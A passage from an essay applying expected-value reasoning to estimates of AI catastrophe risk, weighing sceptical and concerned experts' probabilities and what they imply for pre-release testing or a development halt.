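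For AI, the size of the possible loss makes even small probabilities important. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12 per cent is right, and a 10 per cent chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent is right. The official should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.1 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the estimate that the official considers probably wrong. Even the sceptics' estimate implies an expected loss of about ten million lives in a world of about eight billion people.

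Ng's estimate of one in 10 million amounts to an expected loss of only 800 lives, which would justify very little action. But a listener would have to be almost certain that Ng was right before acting on his estimate. Someone who gave a 99 per cent chance to Ng's estimate and a 1 per cent chance to Hinton's estimate of 50 per cent would put the risk at about 0.5 per cent, 50,000 times Ng's figure.

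Anybody can invent a disaster and attach a high probability to it, so this reasoning needs some limit on whose estimates to include. If a stranger says there is a 50 per cent chance that a song will end the world, a sensible listener gives that estimate far less than 1 per cent weight. Hinton's estimate deserves more because he knows the technology and gives reasons that many other informed people have examined and taken seriously. Even if background can't show who is right, it helps to separate warnings that deserve some weight from those that deserve practically none.

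A risk of 2 per cent doesn't by itself justify any particular policy. On the official's figures, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save an expected 17 million lives. A system for testing models before release that did this would almost certainly be worth the money. Before supporting a long halt to AI development, the official would also have to consider the accelerationists' claim that delay causes deaths. Informed people make that claim too, and a small chance that they are right should count in the same way. A halt that cut the risk by a tenth but held back treatments that would have saved more than 17 million people would do more harm than good.
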